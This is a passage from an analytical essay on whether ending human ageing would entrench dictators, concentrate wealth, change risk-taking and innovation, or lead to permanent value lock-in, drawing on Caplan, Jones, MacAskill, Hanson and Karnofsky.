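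Caplan thinks the totalitarian regimes in the Soviet Union and China softened because they failed to solve the problem of succession. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng abandoned much of Maoism, and Gorbachev's mild reforms got out of control. Caplan rejects the common explanation that the regimes' economic systems proved unworkable, because Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their subjects starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. A totalitarian ruler who never had to be replaced would avoid the succession problem, and Caplan considers it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition.

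Caplan may be right, but he is probably too confident. If Stalin had faced even a 2% chance of overthrow each year, he would have had about a 23% chance of lasting from 1953 to 2026, and Mao about a 37% chance of lasting from 1976 to 2026. Caplan's claim requires the risk to have been well below 1% a year. Both men went long periods without a serious internal threat, so the risk may have been low, but a few decades of security are weak evidence that they would have been secure for many more.

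Succession is only part of Caplan's explanation. The successors lost faith largely because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea has, but it then learns little from other countries and falls behind them economically and militarily. Caplan concludes that totalitarianism would be most stable if it covered the whole world, because there would be no other countries to compare it with or compete against. A dictator who didn't age would still have to choose between openness and isolation if he ruled only one country.

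Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000. He calls the figure guesswork. He lowers it to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and raises it to 25% if only one is left. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

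Neither estimate isolates the effect of longer lives. Caplan says only that stable totalitarianism would be "a little more likely" if people lived forever, which suggests he thinks longer lives matter much less than world government. He adds that it would be "madness to force everyone to die of old age" to prevent this. He would instead leave individuals free to use new technologies and watch closely how governments use them. His judgement depends on the added risk being small, which seems plausible while there are many independent states.

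### Fortunes and lifetime posts

Wealth can keep growing for as long as its owner lives. If a fortune, after tax and spending, grows 1% a year faster than the economy, it becomes 2.7 times larger relative to the economy in a century, 145 times larger in 500 years and about 21,000 times larger in 1,000. A person who began with a millionth of a country's wealth would own about 2% of it after 1,000 years.

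Death now interrupts the growth of fortunes. Suppose that a fortune is inherited once every 30 years, that the state takes 40% (the top rate of the American federal estate tax), and that two children split the rest. Each child receives 30%, which is equivalent to losing 4% a year over 30 years. Each heir's fortune would shrink relative to the economy even if its investments grew 1% a year faster than the economy. If deaths came only once every 1,000 years, the loss would be about 0.1% a year.

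In practice, rich families avoid much of the tax, and their children often marry other rich people, so death disperses fortunes less than this. Old fortunes can't all outgrow the economy indefinitely, because together they would eventually exceed everything there is to own, and returns would fall as more money went into the same investments. Owners also make mistakes, such as keeping everything in one company. With an average return of 7% a year and a typical yearly swing of 30%, such a fortune has a median growth rate of only about 2.5% (0.07 − 0.3²/2). Most such fortunes would grow more slowly than the average while a lucky few became enormous, so luck alone could concentrate wealth over time.

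Young people would be at a disadvantage. Today they can expect to inherit some of their elders' wealth eventually, though often not until late middle age. Without ageing, inheritance would almost stop, and young people would depend on wages and gifts while competing for land and shares with people who had been saving for centuries. Companies and foundations can already own property forever, but their managers change. If founders didn't age, one with a controlling share of the votes could run the same company for as long as it survived.

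Posts that people hold for life would be affected even more directly. The nine judges of the US Supreme Court may serve until they die, though many retire, and a seat now opens every two or three years. If judges left only by dying, and each had a 0.1% chance of dying in any year, a seat would open about every 111 years, and most presidents would never appoint a judge. Monarchs and popes would stay even longer on average than dictators, who face more attempts to remove them.

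### Replacing death with rules

Sandberg thinks term limits are a simple answer for positions like these, perhaps with a rule that nobody may hold the same job for more than a century. Many constitutions already include term limits. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by Kristin McKie on leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018. About a third tried to get round the limit, and about half of those failed. So limits removed roughly five out of six leaders, which is a good record for a rule that constrains the most powerful person in the country.

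Term limits work least well under dictators, where they are needed most. As a commenter on *Forever Leaders*, an online discussion of undying rulers, points out, ignoring legal limits is part of what makes someone a dictator. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found 13 authoritarian leaders who extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009. Twelve of them stayed for at least another decade, died in office, or both. Today, ageing eventually removes even the rulers who evade their limits. Without it, many countries could end up with permanent rulers even if only one leader in six evaded them.

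Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping have both removed limits on how long they can rule, and both have shown an interest in longer lives. Putin reset the count of his presidential terms in 2020, which lets him stay in office until 2036, when he will be 83. China abolished its two-term limit for presidents under Xi in 2018. In September 2025, Reuters reported that an open microphone at a military parade in Beijing had caught the two men discussing organ transplants and the possibility of people living to 150 this century. Rulers like them would probably be among the first to get any treatment that worked, though the conversation doesn't show that either man expects to benefit.

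Limits would also have to depend on time in office. Mandatory retirement ages would make little sense, because in a constant population with a 0.1% death rate about 93% of people would be over 70. The limits would have to cover more than one office, since a leader can keep power through another post. From 2008 to 2012, Dmitry Medvedev was formally Russia's president while Putin held more power. Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up the presidency of Kazakhstan in 2019 but kept much of his influence as head of its Security Council, until his successor pushed him out in 2022. Another commenter on *Forever Leaders* recommends choosing officials by lot and replacing them often, as ancient Athens did, so that they would have no political career to prolong.

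The closest substitute for inheritance tax is a yearly tax on wealth. A yearly tax of 1.7% takes about as much as a 40% tax every 30 years. But owners can hide assets or move abroad, and most European countries that taxed net wealth every year in 1990 have since dropped the tax. Many legal systems based on English law also have a rule against perpetuities, which stops owners from controlling what happens to property too far into the future. The traditional rule lets an arrangement stay unsettled until 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when it began. Without ageing, that person might live another 1,000 years, so legislators would have to replace the lifetime with a fixed number of years.

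Cotton-Barratt likes the idea of term limits but does not expect societies to adopt them widely enough. He guesses that an ideal society would have ended ageing and, very tentatively, that ending it would make our present society worse. He may be too pessimistic about democracies. They already limit terms in their highest offices or hold regular elections for them, and would mainly need to extend that principle to judges, legislators and owners. This would be easiest before a treatment exists, when nobody knows who will be in office and stand to lose from the change.

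The usual way to get officeholders to accept a new term limit is to exempt them. The amendment that limited American presidents to two terms did not apply to Harry Truman, who was in office when Congress proposed it. The exemption mattered little, because Truman left office in 1953 and died in 1972. A similar exemption for rulers who didn't age could last for centuries.

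## Whether longer lives would make people more cautious or more inventive

The estimates so far mostly assume that people who don't age would behave as people do now, only for longer. But someone with centuries ahead might take fewer risks, or try more new things. This matters for the third premise of the stagnation argument, that nothing else makes up for slower replacement. More inventive people could make up for some of it, while more cautious people would make the slowdown worse than estimated from turnover alone.

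### What a small risk of death would cost

A person who accepts a 1-in-10,000 risk of death gives up one ten-thousandth of their expected remaining life. That is about 1.5 days for someone with 40 years left and about 36 days for someone with 1,000. *The Immortality Trap*, an essay by a 20-year-old blogger, applies this to a ten-mile car journey in the United States, where the chance of death is about 1 in 8.3 million. The journey now reduces the blogger's expected remaining life by about 4 minutes, and would reduce it by about 62 minutes if people lived 1,000 years. The essay predicts that people would stop taking such risks for small conveniences, and that civilisation would stagnate as a result.

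People would also gain much more from avoiding danger. Suppose a 30-year-old has a 0.1% yearly risk of a fatal accident and will otherwise die at 80. Halving the accident risk adds about seven months to their life expectancy. If they did not age and could die only in an accident, halving the risk would add 1,000 years.

A population could become more cautious without anyone changing their behaviour, because reckless people would die sooner. If half of a generation had a 0.05% chance of dying each year and the other half, who took more risks, had a 0.2% chance, the risk-takers would make up 32% of the survivors after 500 years and 18% after 1,000. Today ageing kills both groups before the difference becomes large.

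Counting expected years exaggerates the case for caution, though, unless people care as much about a year in the distant future as about next year. Economists put a price on small risks using the value of a statistical life, which is what a group of people would pay between them to prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, the value is $10 million. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, gives a formula that links this value to life expectancy. (This is Charles Jones, who modelled shrinking populations.) Without a term for growth, it is

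value of a life = *v* / (ρ + *m*)

where *v* is the value of one year of life, *m* is the hazard rate, and ρ is the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year that a person has to wait for it. The table takes *v* as $125,000, a figure Jones uses as an example.

| Discount rate | Value with 40 years left on average | Value with 1,000 years left on average | Increase |
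| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $5 million | $125 million | 25 times |
| 1% | $3.6 million | $11.4 million | 3.2 times |
| 3% | $2.3 million | $4.0 million | 1.8 times |

At a discount rate of 3%, ending ageing would less than double the value of a life. People might pay nearly twice as much for a safer car, but they would be unlikely to give up driving. If the value of a life rises over time, the effect is the same as a lower discount rate, which makes the case for caution somewhat stronger.

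The blogger also cites official American figures in which the value of a statistical life rose fivefold between 1982 and 2023, while GDP per person grew only 2.5 times, and concludes that wealth alone can't explain the rise. But Jones cites two studies that tracked the value of life over time and found it rising roughly twice as fast as income. At that rate, a 2.5-fold rise in income could explain the whole increase, since it would raise the value of life about sixfold (2.5²) even without longer lives. However, Jones also cites a comparison across many studies in which the value of life rises more slowly than income.

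### Whether richer societies should give up growth for safety

Jones's main question is whether a society that gets richer should eventually stop taking risks for the sake of growth. He starts with what he calls a Russian roulette model. Research usually produces an idea that raises consumption by a fraction *g*, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills the person who chose it. Research is then worthwhile roughly when

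*g* > *V* × π / (1 − π)

where *V* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. If *V* is 3.5, Jones's rough figure for the United States, and a success raises consumption by 2%, people should accept a risk of death of up to about 0.57%. If *V* were ten times higher, they should accept only about 0.06%.

*V* rises with wealth if rich people get little pleasure from consuming more but still value extra years of life. In that case, *V* eventually becomes so high that even a tiny risk of disaster outweighs the gain from research, and research should stop.

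A successful idea improves every remaining year of a person's life, and a disaster destroys every remaining year, so the number of years cancels out when people weigh one against the other. Someone with 1,000 years left has both more to lose and more to gain than someone with 40. Ending ageing could therefore make people much more careful about motorcycling, which gives a few hours of pleasure, without making them more afraid of research that would permanently improve their lives.

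Long-lived people would, however, have more reason to wait. Someone with 40 years left who waits ten years for a safety trial loses a quarter of the time they could have enjoyed an invention, while someone with 1,000 years left loses only 1%. Long-lived people would probably demand more testing before accepting a dangerous technology, which would slow some inventions and prevent some disasters.

Research can also make life safer, so Jones's second model has two kinds of ideas, some that raise consumption and some that save lives. People choose how to divide scientists and workers between them. If the pleasure from extra consumption falls fast enough as people grow richer, they steadily shift scientists and workers towards saving lives. Across the parameter values Jones tries, long-run consumption growth is between 33% and 79% of the fastest rate that could be sustained, and averages 56%.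 In one detailed example, consumption grows by 1.3% a year when 3.2% was feasible, though total output still grows by 3.2% because it includes life-saving goods. If the pleasure from extra consumption falls more slowly, people shift scientists and workers towards consumption instead.

American data fit the shift towards safety fairly well. Health research rose from about 7% of all research spending in 1960 to around 25% in 2007, and medical equipment and drugs rose from about 4% of patents in 1963 to over 13% in 1999. Jones warns that other causes could explain these trends. His model also describes what people would ideally choose, and real health systems may not match that.

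In this model, wealth shifts workers into saving lives, and ending ageing could weaken that shift. The incentive to move them depends on the death rate multiplied by the value of each life. Under the simplified formula above, this is *vm*/(ρ + *m*). If ending ageing cut *m* from 2.5% to 0.1%, the product would stay the same with no discounting but fall to about a fourteenth at a 3% discount rate. Each death would be a greater loss, but there would be far fewer deaths to prevent. A society without ageing might therefore put less effort into staying alive than ours does, and could move many medical researchers to other work. This is a rough guide because the formula uses the same risk of death for all ages, and expensive treatments for ageing could absorb the savings.

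### Why older people take fewer risks

Young adults are the most willing to take risks, even though they have the most years to lose. *Identifying the effect of age on willingness to take risks* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2018) followed representative samples of Dutch and German adults over time. The effect of age is hard to isolate because age is the current year minus the year of birth, so growing older, belonging to a particular generation and living through a particular year can look the same in the data. Dohmen and colleagues separated these effects by assuming that a year affects people's attitudes through the state of the economy, measured mainly by GDP growth.

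"Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course" found that willingness to take risks falls steadily until about age 65 and more slowly after that. If a society's median age rose by ten years, average willingness would fall by 0.23 standard deviations, about half the usual gap between men and women. The paper equates this drop with about 6% less self-employment, which would affect the supply of new firms.

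This line can't be reliably extended to people who are centuries old. The blog post *The Immortality Trap* does so, estimating that a 500-year-old would be 8.5 times as risk-averse as a 20-year-old, though the blogger admits that the data stop at about age 85. In a population of constant size with a 0.1% annual death rate, the median age would be about 690 instead of roughly 40. Extending Dohmen and colleagues' estimate to that population would lower average willingness to take risks by 15 standard deviations, which is absurd.

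As with settled opinions, how much of the decline in risk tolerance would remain in a world without ageing depends on how much of it comes from bodily ageing, from experience and from having little time left. Brooks, Sangiorgi and colleagues (2018), in *Why are older investors less willing to take financial risks?*, tried to separate some of these causes using over half a million questionnaires from clients of British financial advisers. On a ten-point scale of risk tolerance, a 30-year-old scored about 1.2 points higher than an 80-year-old. After they allowed for gender, the length of the planned investment and the client's ability to bear losses, the gap shrank to between 0.8 and 1.1 points. So a short horizon seems to explain part of the gap, but not most of it.

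Researchers disagree about whether cognitive decline explains the rest. Brooks and colleagues found no sign that it does. Older clients were less likely than younger ones to give noncommittal answers, at least until their seventies, which suggests they understood the questions. But Brooks and colleagues also cite an estimate that cognitive decline accounts for half of the age-related fall in willingness to take financial risks. Experience doesn't look like the main cause in their data, since clients with more investing experience were more willing to take risks.

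According to *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Rui Mata and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of laboratory tasks and concluded that the effect of age on risk-taking depends heavily on how much learning a task requires. Older people took fewer risks than younger ones in a game where each pump of a simulated balloon earns money until the balloon bursts, but more risks in a card game where players must discover which decks lose money over time. Some older players may keep choosing bad decks because they are slower to recognise them, in which case better learning would make them more careful.

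Mata also co-wrote a study that followed 44,076 Germans between 2004 and 2014. He notes in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk-Taking Propensity Changes, Especially in Young Adulthood and in Older Age* that the way risk-taking changes with age may differ between areas of life. A person could become more careful with savings while staying just as willing to try a new idea.

### More time to use what people find

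Longer lives could make people more inventive because exploring new options, rather than exploiting known ones, is more worthwhile when there is more time to use what one finds. Suppose a diner's usual restaurant scores 7 out of 10. A new one has a 20% chance of scoring 9 and an 80% chance of scoring 4, so a first visit scores 5 on average, 2 points less than the usual place. But if the new place is better, the diner gains 2 points on every later visit, an expected gain of 0.4 points each time. Trying it is therefore worthwhile only if the diner will eat out more than five times after that first visit.

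Psychologists have found some evidence that people respond in this way to how much time they expect to have left. Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory holds that people turn from learning and exploration towards emotionally meaningful goals as their remaining time shrinks (Chu and Carstensen, 2022, *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*). The Association for Psychological Science's *Bring the Family Address* reports an experiment in which older and younger people preferred different advertisements. The difference disappeared when the researchers asked people to imagine that a medical advance would let them live 20 years longer than they expected.

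If that result holds generally, some of the apparent rigidity of old age would disappear as soon as people believed they had more time, even before any treatment had repaired their brains. The evidence is thin, though, because imagining an extra 20 years and choosing an advertisement are very different from having another 1,000 years and changing career. When other researchers gave a similar instruction to people in their seventies and eighties, it did not change their preference for familiar company.

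In the simplest version of the problem, where the options never change, the total amount of exploring a person should do also grows only with the logarithm of the number of years they have left. Someone with 25 times as many years ahead should do less than twice as much exploring in total and spend nearly all the extra time exploiting what they had found. In a changing world, people must keep exploring because their knowledge goes out of date, but if everyone mostly exploited what they knew, the world would change more slowly.

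Discounting also limits the effect. If a project uses one year's output and has a 10% chance of adding 0.2 of a year's output in every later year, its expected gain is 0.02 of a year's output per year. The project is worthwhile if its discounted expected gains add up to more than one year's output.

| Discount rate | Gains over 30 years | Gains over 1,000 years | Gains over all future years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
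| 0% | 0.6 | 20 | unlimited |
| 1% | 0.52 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With no discounting, the project is a bad investment for someone with 30 years left and an excellent one for someone with 1,000. At a discount rate of 3%, it isn't worthwhile even for someone certain to live forever. For someone with a very long life, it is worthwhile only if the rate is below 2%. Longer lives would therefore encourage long-term projects a lot if people are patient but only a little if they aren't, and nobody knows how patient people would be if they expected to live for centuries.

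For many inventions, the inventor's lifespan isn't the main limit. A patent normally lasts 20 years, so it would protect expected gains of only 0.4 for this project, even without discounting. Companies and governments can already invest for longer than a human life, and a shareholder who will die in ten years can sell shares whose price reflects profits expected after that. Longer lives should matter most for investments that people can't sell, above all their own education.

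### Longer training and second careers

Suppose that retraining takes five years without pay and then raises a person's output by 20%. At a discount rate of 3%, it costs the equivalent of 4.6 years of present output. A 30-year-old who will retire at 65 gains only 3.4 years' worth, so retraining is a mistake. If that person did not age, never retired and had a 0.1% yearly risk of death, they would gain 5.5 years' worth. The longer horizon makes retraining worthwhile, even at a discount rate that rules out the invented project.

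A systematic review, *Future Time Perspective in the Work Context*, found that people who see their future at work as open-ended tend to be more motivated by learning and growth. But these people may also, for example, be healthier or have better jobs, so the review doesn't show that more time would make everyone want to retrain.

Retraining is also easier for people who can still learn quickly. Brooks and colleagues cite evidence that ageing usually reduces working memory and processing speed, and that older people find it harder to do several things at once. Estimates of the age at which this begins to harm decisions range from about 55 in the card game to 70 in investing. Some researchers think middle-aged people make the best financial decisions, because they have gained experience and kept most of their mental abilities. A cure for ageing that worked on the brain could keep people at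 that peak indefinitely.

For longer lives to make people more inventive, their mental peak would have to last. *The Immortality Trap* compares a 100-year life in which people stay at their peak until 80 with a 1,000-year life in which the peak ends at 300. It counts 52 productive years in the first and 152 in the second, or 0.52 and 0.15 per year lived, and recommends the shorter life. Output per year lived is the right measure if the size of the population is fixed. But people in the second case spend 700 years past their peak, so their minds still age. If the peak began at 28, as the essay's first case implies, and lasted for the rest of a 1,000-year life, there would be 0.97 productive years per year lived.

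### Which effects have evidence behind them

Researchers have measured how willingness to take risks and some kinds of learning decline with age, and they have roughly estimated how the value of life rises with income. All of this evidence comes from people who age. The evidence for the effect of expecting a longer life comes only from imagined scenarios and correlations, and any estimate of how much more physically cautious people might become rests on theory.

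Longer lives would probably make people more cautious in some ways and less in others. People would have more reason to avoid risks to their lives and to wait for dangerous inventions to become safer. They would have less reason to fear losses they could recover from, since losing ten years of savings is a disaster for someone with 20 years left but a small setback for someone with 1,000. Most new ideas, firms and careers risk losses of this recoverable kind, so longer lives would be more likely to encourage experiments in science and business than to discourage them, provided that treatment keeps minds able to learn. The gain could be small if people stay impatient.

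This would make up for some of the lost turnover in science and the economy, where people can benefit personally from trying new things. It would help much less with moral views, since people gain little from improving them. A longer future also gives people in power a stronger reason to hold on to what they have.

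## Whether slower change could become permanent

Lock-in could prevent a society from ever becoming what it otherwise would have, whereas a 300-year stagnation followed by recovery would only delay it. The fourth premise of the stagnation argument, that the slowdown damages the long-run future, is therefore much easier to defend if ending ageing could lead to lock-in.

### What counts as permanent

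Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in more exactly in *AGI and Lock-in*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.) On their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have more than a trivial probability. Values become locked in worldwide when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and are very unlikely to adopt values outside that set.

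On this definition, a locked-in society can still change a great deal. If either the United States or China became the world's single dominant power, its government might look completely different a few centuries later. But the long-run future could depend on which country had become dominant.

The philosopher William MacAskill quotes this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and thinks it is the best available, but he finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a state that nobody can escape, whereas in some of the cases that worry him most, the people in charge could change their minds but never do. The line between lock-in and weaker effects is also blurred, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable". He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An event has this effect if history could easily have gone another way, the consequences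 last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they change how good we should expect the future to be.

This wording makes it easier for ending ageing to qualify in one respect, because a society of 700-year-olds who could revise their morality but never did would count. However, the slowdown would have to last a very long time. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and a 1,000-year delay is 0.0002% of 500 million years.

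### Death as a brake

MacAskill thinks change could stop in the future even though it has been constant in the past. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot. In his view, people who wanted to control the future have failed partly because they died, couldn't determine the next generation's values, and couldn't build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes after their deaths. He calls death a "natural brake" on how long any set of values or power structure lasts.

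To show what might happen if death did not remove dictators, MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer or trained an AI to imitate him very closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last forever if no outsider interfered, and that something similar could happen if people stopped ageing biologically.

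The biological case seems much weaker, because the copies do most of the work in this example. A Stalin who merely didn't age would have one body and would need deputies, some of whom would want his job. Even if none of them ever moved against him, at a 0.07% yearly risk of death he would have only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being alive after 10,000 years. Backup copies change this. Suppose that three copies of a ruler exist in different places, that each has a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and that the survivors replace any that are lost. If the dangers are independent, all three disappear in the same year only once in a million years on average. (An enemy who hunted down all three at once would not be an independent danger.)

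Ending ageing could still make a regime's values last much longer. Suppose each change of ruler has a 10% chance of overturning those values, and nothing else can overturn them. If rulers last 20 years, the values have about a 0.5% chance of surviving the 50 changes in 1,000 years. If rulers last 1,000 years, which would require almost complete safety from rivals, the values face about one change in that time and have roughly a 90% chance of surviving. But over 100,000 years they would face about 100 changes, and their chance of surviving would fall to 0.003%. On these assumptions, ending ageing makes the values last 50 times as long but doesn't make them permanent.

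### Routes to lock-in that work even if people die

MacAskill's other mechanisms are meant to keep a ruler's wishes in force after death. One is an institution run by AI. A dominant power that wanted to preserve a constitution could train an AI to understand it and aim to enforce it, then design all military and police AIs and robots to obey it. The power would store copies of the original AI in several places and, as the working systems learned and changed, reload a copy to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify what the other's AIs were built to do.

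Slower change could also become permanent if people design their successors. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens who had been designed to approve of him. MacAskill suggests that Planck's principle may also be true of morality, in which case moral progress needs newcomers whose views nobody has fixed in advance. Even without a dictator, that progress could stop if each generation designed the next to share its moral views, because newcomers would no longer bring new ones.

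People may also learn to modify themselves precisely. A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. MacAskill expects social pressure to tempt moderate people too, for example to make themselves permanently unable to sympathise with views their community finds repugnant.

He also describes several developments that would remove outside disturbances. Inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything it could. A single world power would face no competitors. If territory became much easier to defend than to attack, as might be true of distant star systems, whoever settled it first could keep it.

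| Mechanism | Does it need an end to ageing? |
| --- | --- |
| Rulers who stay in power themselves | Yes, and permanent rule probably needs backup copies too |
| People who fix their own convictions | Mostly, because the convictions otherwise die with them |
| AI that enforces a constitution | No, because the AI outlasts its founders |
| Designed successors | No, because it works through new generations |
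| No new inventions, no rivals, or territory that is easy to defend | No, because heirs and institutions can hold power too |

Most of these routes would therefore stay open even if everybody still died at 80, so letting people die of ageing would be a poor safeguard against them. Ending ageing would still add some risk. MacAskill points out that rulers with indefinite lifespans would have a selfish reason to secure their power permanently, whereas mortal rulers would have a reason to do so only if they cared what happened after their death. A 75-year-old dictator who would otherwise die too soon might also live until AI could enforce his constitution.

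MacAskill calls a related process "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can secure itself for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, then those to secure the next 40, and so on. This works only if each step is safer than the one before. With a 10% chance of losing power in every period, the government would have a 48% chance of surviving seven periods, or 1,270 years, but would eventually fall. If the risk halved each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. For anything to last indefinitely, its yearly risk of ending has to keep shrinking towards zero. Ending ageing alone can't achieve that, because the risk from accidents and violence remains.

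MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future (roughly, how much the remaining possible futures differ in how good they are) to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of this fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control from people. He doesn't say how much each of those causes contributes, so the figure is not an estimate of the harm that longer lives would do.

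### Why immortality is not enough

The economist Robin Hanson had already raised the main objection to this argument in his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable or to take over the world. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but people keep changing what it does, and over time it stops working properly. It is also easy to imagine many immortals competing with one another instead of one taking over. Bacteria compete fiercely, and until recently biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal.

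The examples of firms and nations are weaker evidence than they look, because these organisations outlive their members. Nobody has observed a nation whose members stay the same for 500 years, and a nation's values may change because its citizens die and their children think differently. A reader of Hanson's post makes a similar point about firms, which lose their founders and much of what the founders knew.

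Hanson also notes that people change their values during their lives, but the long panel surveys suggest that this change is slow. If people kept drifting in random directions at the average rate in those surveys, after 1,000 years they would typically be about 0.7 standard deviations from where they began. Their values would not be permanent, but this drift would be too small to replace the change that generational turnover now contributes.

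MacAskill's later essay contains a better answer to the point about software. Software fails over time mainly because everything around it changes, while a stored copy stays the same. Checking the working AIs against the original should therefore catch gradual drift in their goals. But it would not settle how the original should apply a constitution to situations its founders never imagined, and values could change with every new interpretation. MacAskill could reply that new situations will become rare once technology has matured, but the arrangement would first have to survive a long period when it would be most fragile. It also depends on giving an AI exactly the intended goal, and Hanson doubts that AIs will have values separate enough from the rest of their minds to stay fixed.

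Hanson and MacAskill disagree about takeover partly because they disagree about how AI will develop. Hanson is sceptical of scenarios in which one AI rapidly outgrows the rest of the world combined, and thinks MacAskill's case in the book relies on them. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill still expects that a small lead in AI could grow into a decisive one. But he also explains how lock-in could occur without a world ruler, if countries each fixed their own constitution and became impossible to conquer. Defenders have often gained an advantage, as with castles and trenches, but later weapons always removed it. He claims that such an advantage might last once there are no new weapons left to invent.

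Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied to an earlier version of Hanson's criticism. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists what has kept societies changing so far: ageing and death, other changes in the population, rulers' limited control over events, natural disruptions, the wish to improve things, and competition between societies. He thinks technology could greatly weaken all of these except perhaps competition. Competition might also end if one country gained an overwhelming lead, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space were easy to defend. He says he is far from confident about any of this.

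Ending ageing and changing nothing else would remove the first item on Karnofsky's list and part of the second. Hanson's objection seems right in that case. The world would probably change more slowly, but rival countries, bad harvests and rulers' mistakes would still disrupt it. MacAskill and Karnofsky can answer Hanson only by adding AI or digital minds to the scenario, and then the end of biological ageing matters much less.

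Hanson also argues that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That may rule out permanent lock-in, but a terrible regime that lasted a billion years would still be an existential catastrophe.

Hanson is more persuasive when he criticises MacAskill's remedies. MacAskill's book proposes keeping many value systems alive, limiting how far any one country can dominate, and perhaps spending centuries on reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices. MacAskill concedes that this is paradoxical, since people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson thinks that any authority strong enough to restrict competition worldwide could itself bring change to a halt. The same danger would apply to a world government set up to enforce term limits on people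 who don't age. National term limits carry less of this risk, because if one country got them wrong, others could still choose differently.

Karnofsky argues that an open society has repeated chances to lock itself in, and may never reopen once it does. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1% each year, there would be a 63% chance of it happening within 1,000 years. This argument applies whether or not people age, but only once permanent lock-in is technically possible.

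### Whether a delay can be made up

If ending ageing only slows progress, the long-run harm could be very small. Will Bradshaw's reason for thinking so, the Technological Completion Conjecture, is plausible because discoveries depend on physical facts that stay the same. A civilisation that invents fusion power 500 years late still gets to use it. Such a delay could matter a lot to the people living through it, who might die of diseases that faster research would have cured, but it would hardly change the total value of a future that lasts for millions of years.

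The conjecture holds only if progress continues. A civilisation whose population shrank until it ran out of researchers might never finish developing its technology. Longer lives would make that less likely, as Charles Jones's model suggested.

Culture has no equivalent guarantee. The closest is the other route to stable values that Hanson discusses, in which societies with different values compete for a very long time until the fittest values become the most common. If that happened, a delay might not affect which values win. But the winning values need not be good. Karnofsky, for example, describes a possible galaxy full of beings that do little except strive for resources.

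A temporary delay in moral change could also become permanent if a society made an irreversible decision during the delay. Suppose that a moral view needs 50 years to win over a society with normal turnover and 130 years to win over one without ageing, as in the crude estimate from American opinion surveys. If both societies adopted a permanent, AI-enforced constitution after 60 years, the first would write the new view into it and the second would write in the old one, extending its delay far beyond 80 years.

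An irreversible decision based on a mistaken old view is probably the most plausible way for ending ageing to do permanent harm, but it requires unlucky timing. The decision has to come after slower turnover has made a difference, which takes many decades, but before society has caught up. If AI makes such decisions possible in the next 20 years, almost the same people will make them whether or not anyone has cured ageing. Slower change would also protect a society that was about to permanently replace a sound old view with a mistaken new one.

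### Whether stagnation would be dangerous

Bradshaw thinks slower technological progress would leave more time to prepare for dangerous inventions. But MacAskill worries in *What We Owe the Future* that a stagnant world would spend longer in a "time of perils", when people can destroy civilisation but can't yet protect it.

He gave a 35% chance that growth would stagnate this century, the most likely of his four broad scenarios. He also thought stagnation might last a very long time. If there is a 90% chance that it lasts a couple of centuries and a 10% chance that it lasts 10,000 years, the expected length is about 1,200 years. His evidence was that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, while productivity has grown no faster than before. He was not estimating the effect of ending ageing.

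The forecaster Eli Lifland argues in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022) that these figures are far too high. He gives stagnation this century a 5% chance and an expected length of 600 years. The 5% matches the combined estimate of a group of five forecasters that included him. He concludes that MacAskill overestimates the resulting risk of extinction by a factor of about ten. His main reason is that he thinks AI is more likely to transform the economy by 2100. He puts the chance at 80%, barring an earlier catastrophe, and calculates that MacAskill's figure is about 33%. He adds that if stagnation seemed likely, some countries would probably try human cloning or genetic enhancement to produce more gifted researchers.

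MacAskill has since moved towards Lifland's view on AI. In 2025 he cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that give AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. His earlier figures imply about a 52% chance (35/67) of stagnation if transformative AI doesn't arrive. If he still accepts that figure and AGI would rule out stagnation, his overall chance of stagnation is now about 5%, close to Lifland's estimate.

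The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, explain precisely how stagnation could be dangerous. They begin by assuming that the yearly risk of existential catastrophe, δ, depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The chance that civilisation survives indefinitely is then

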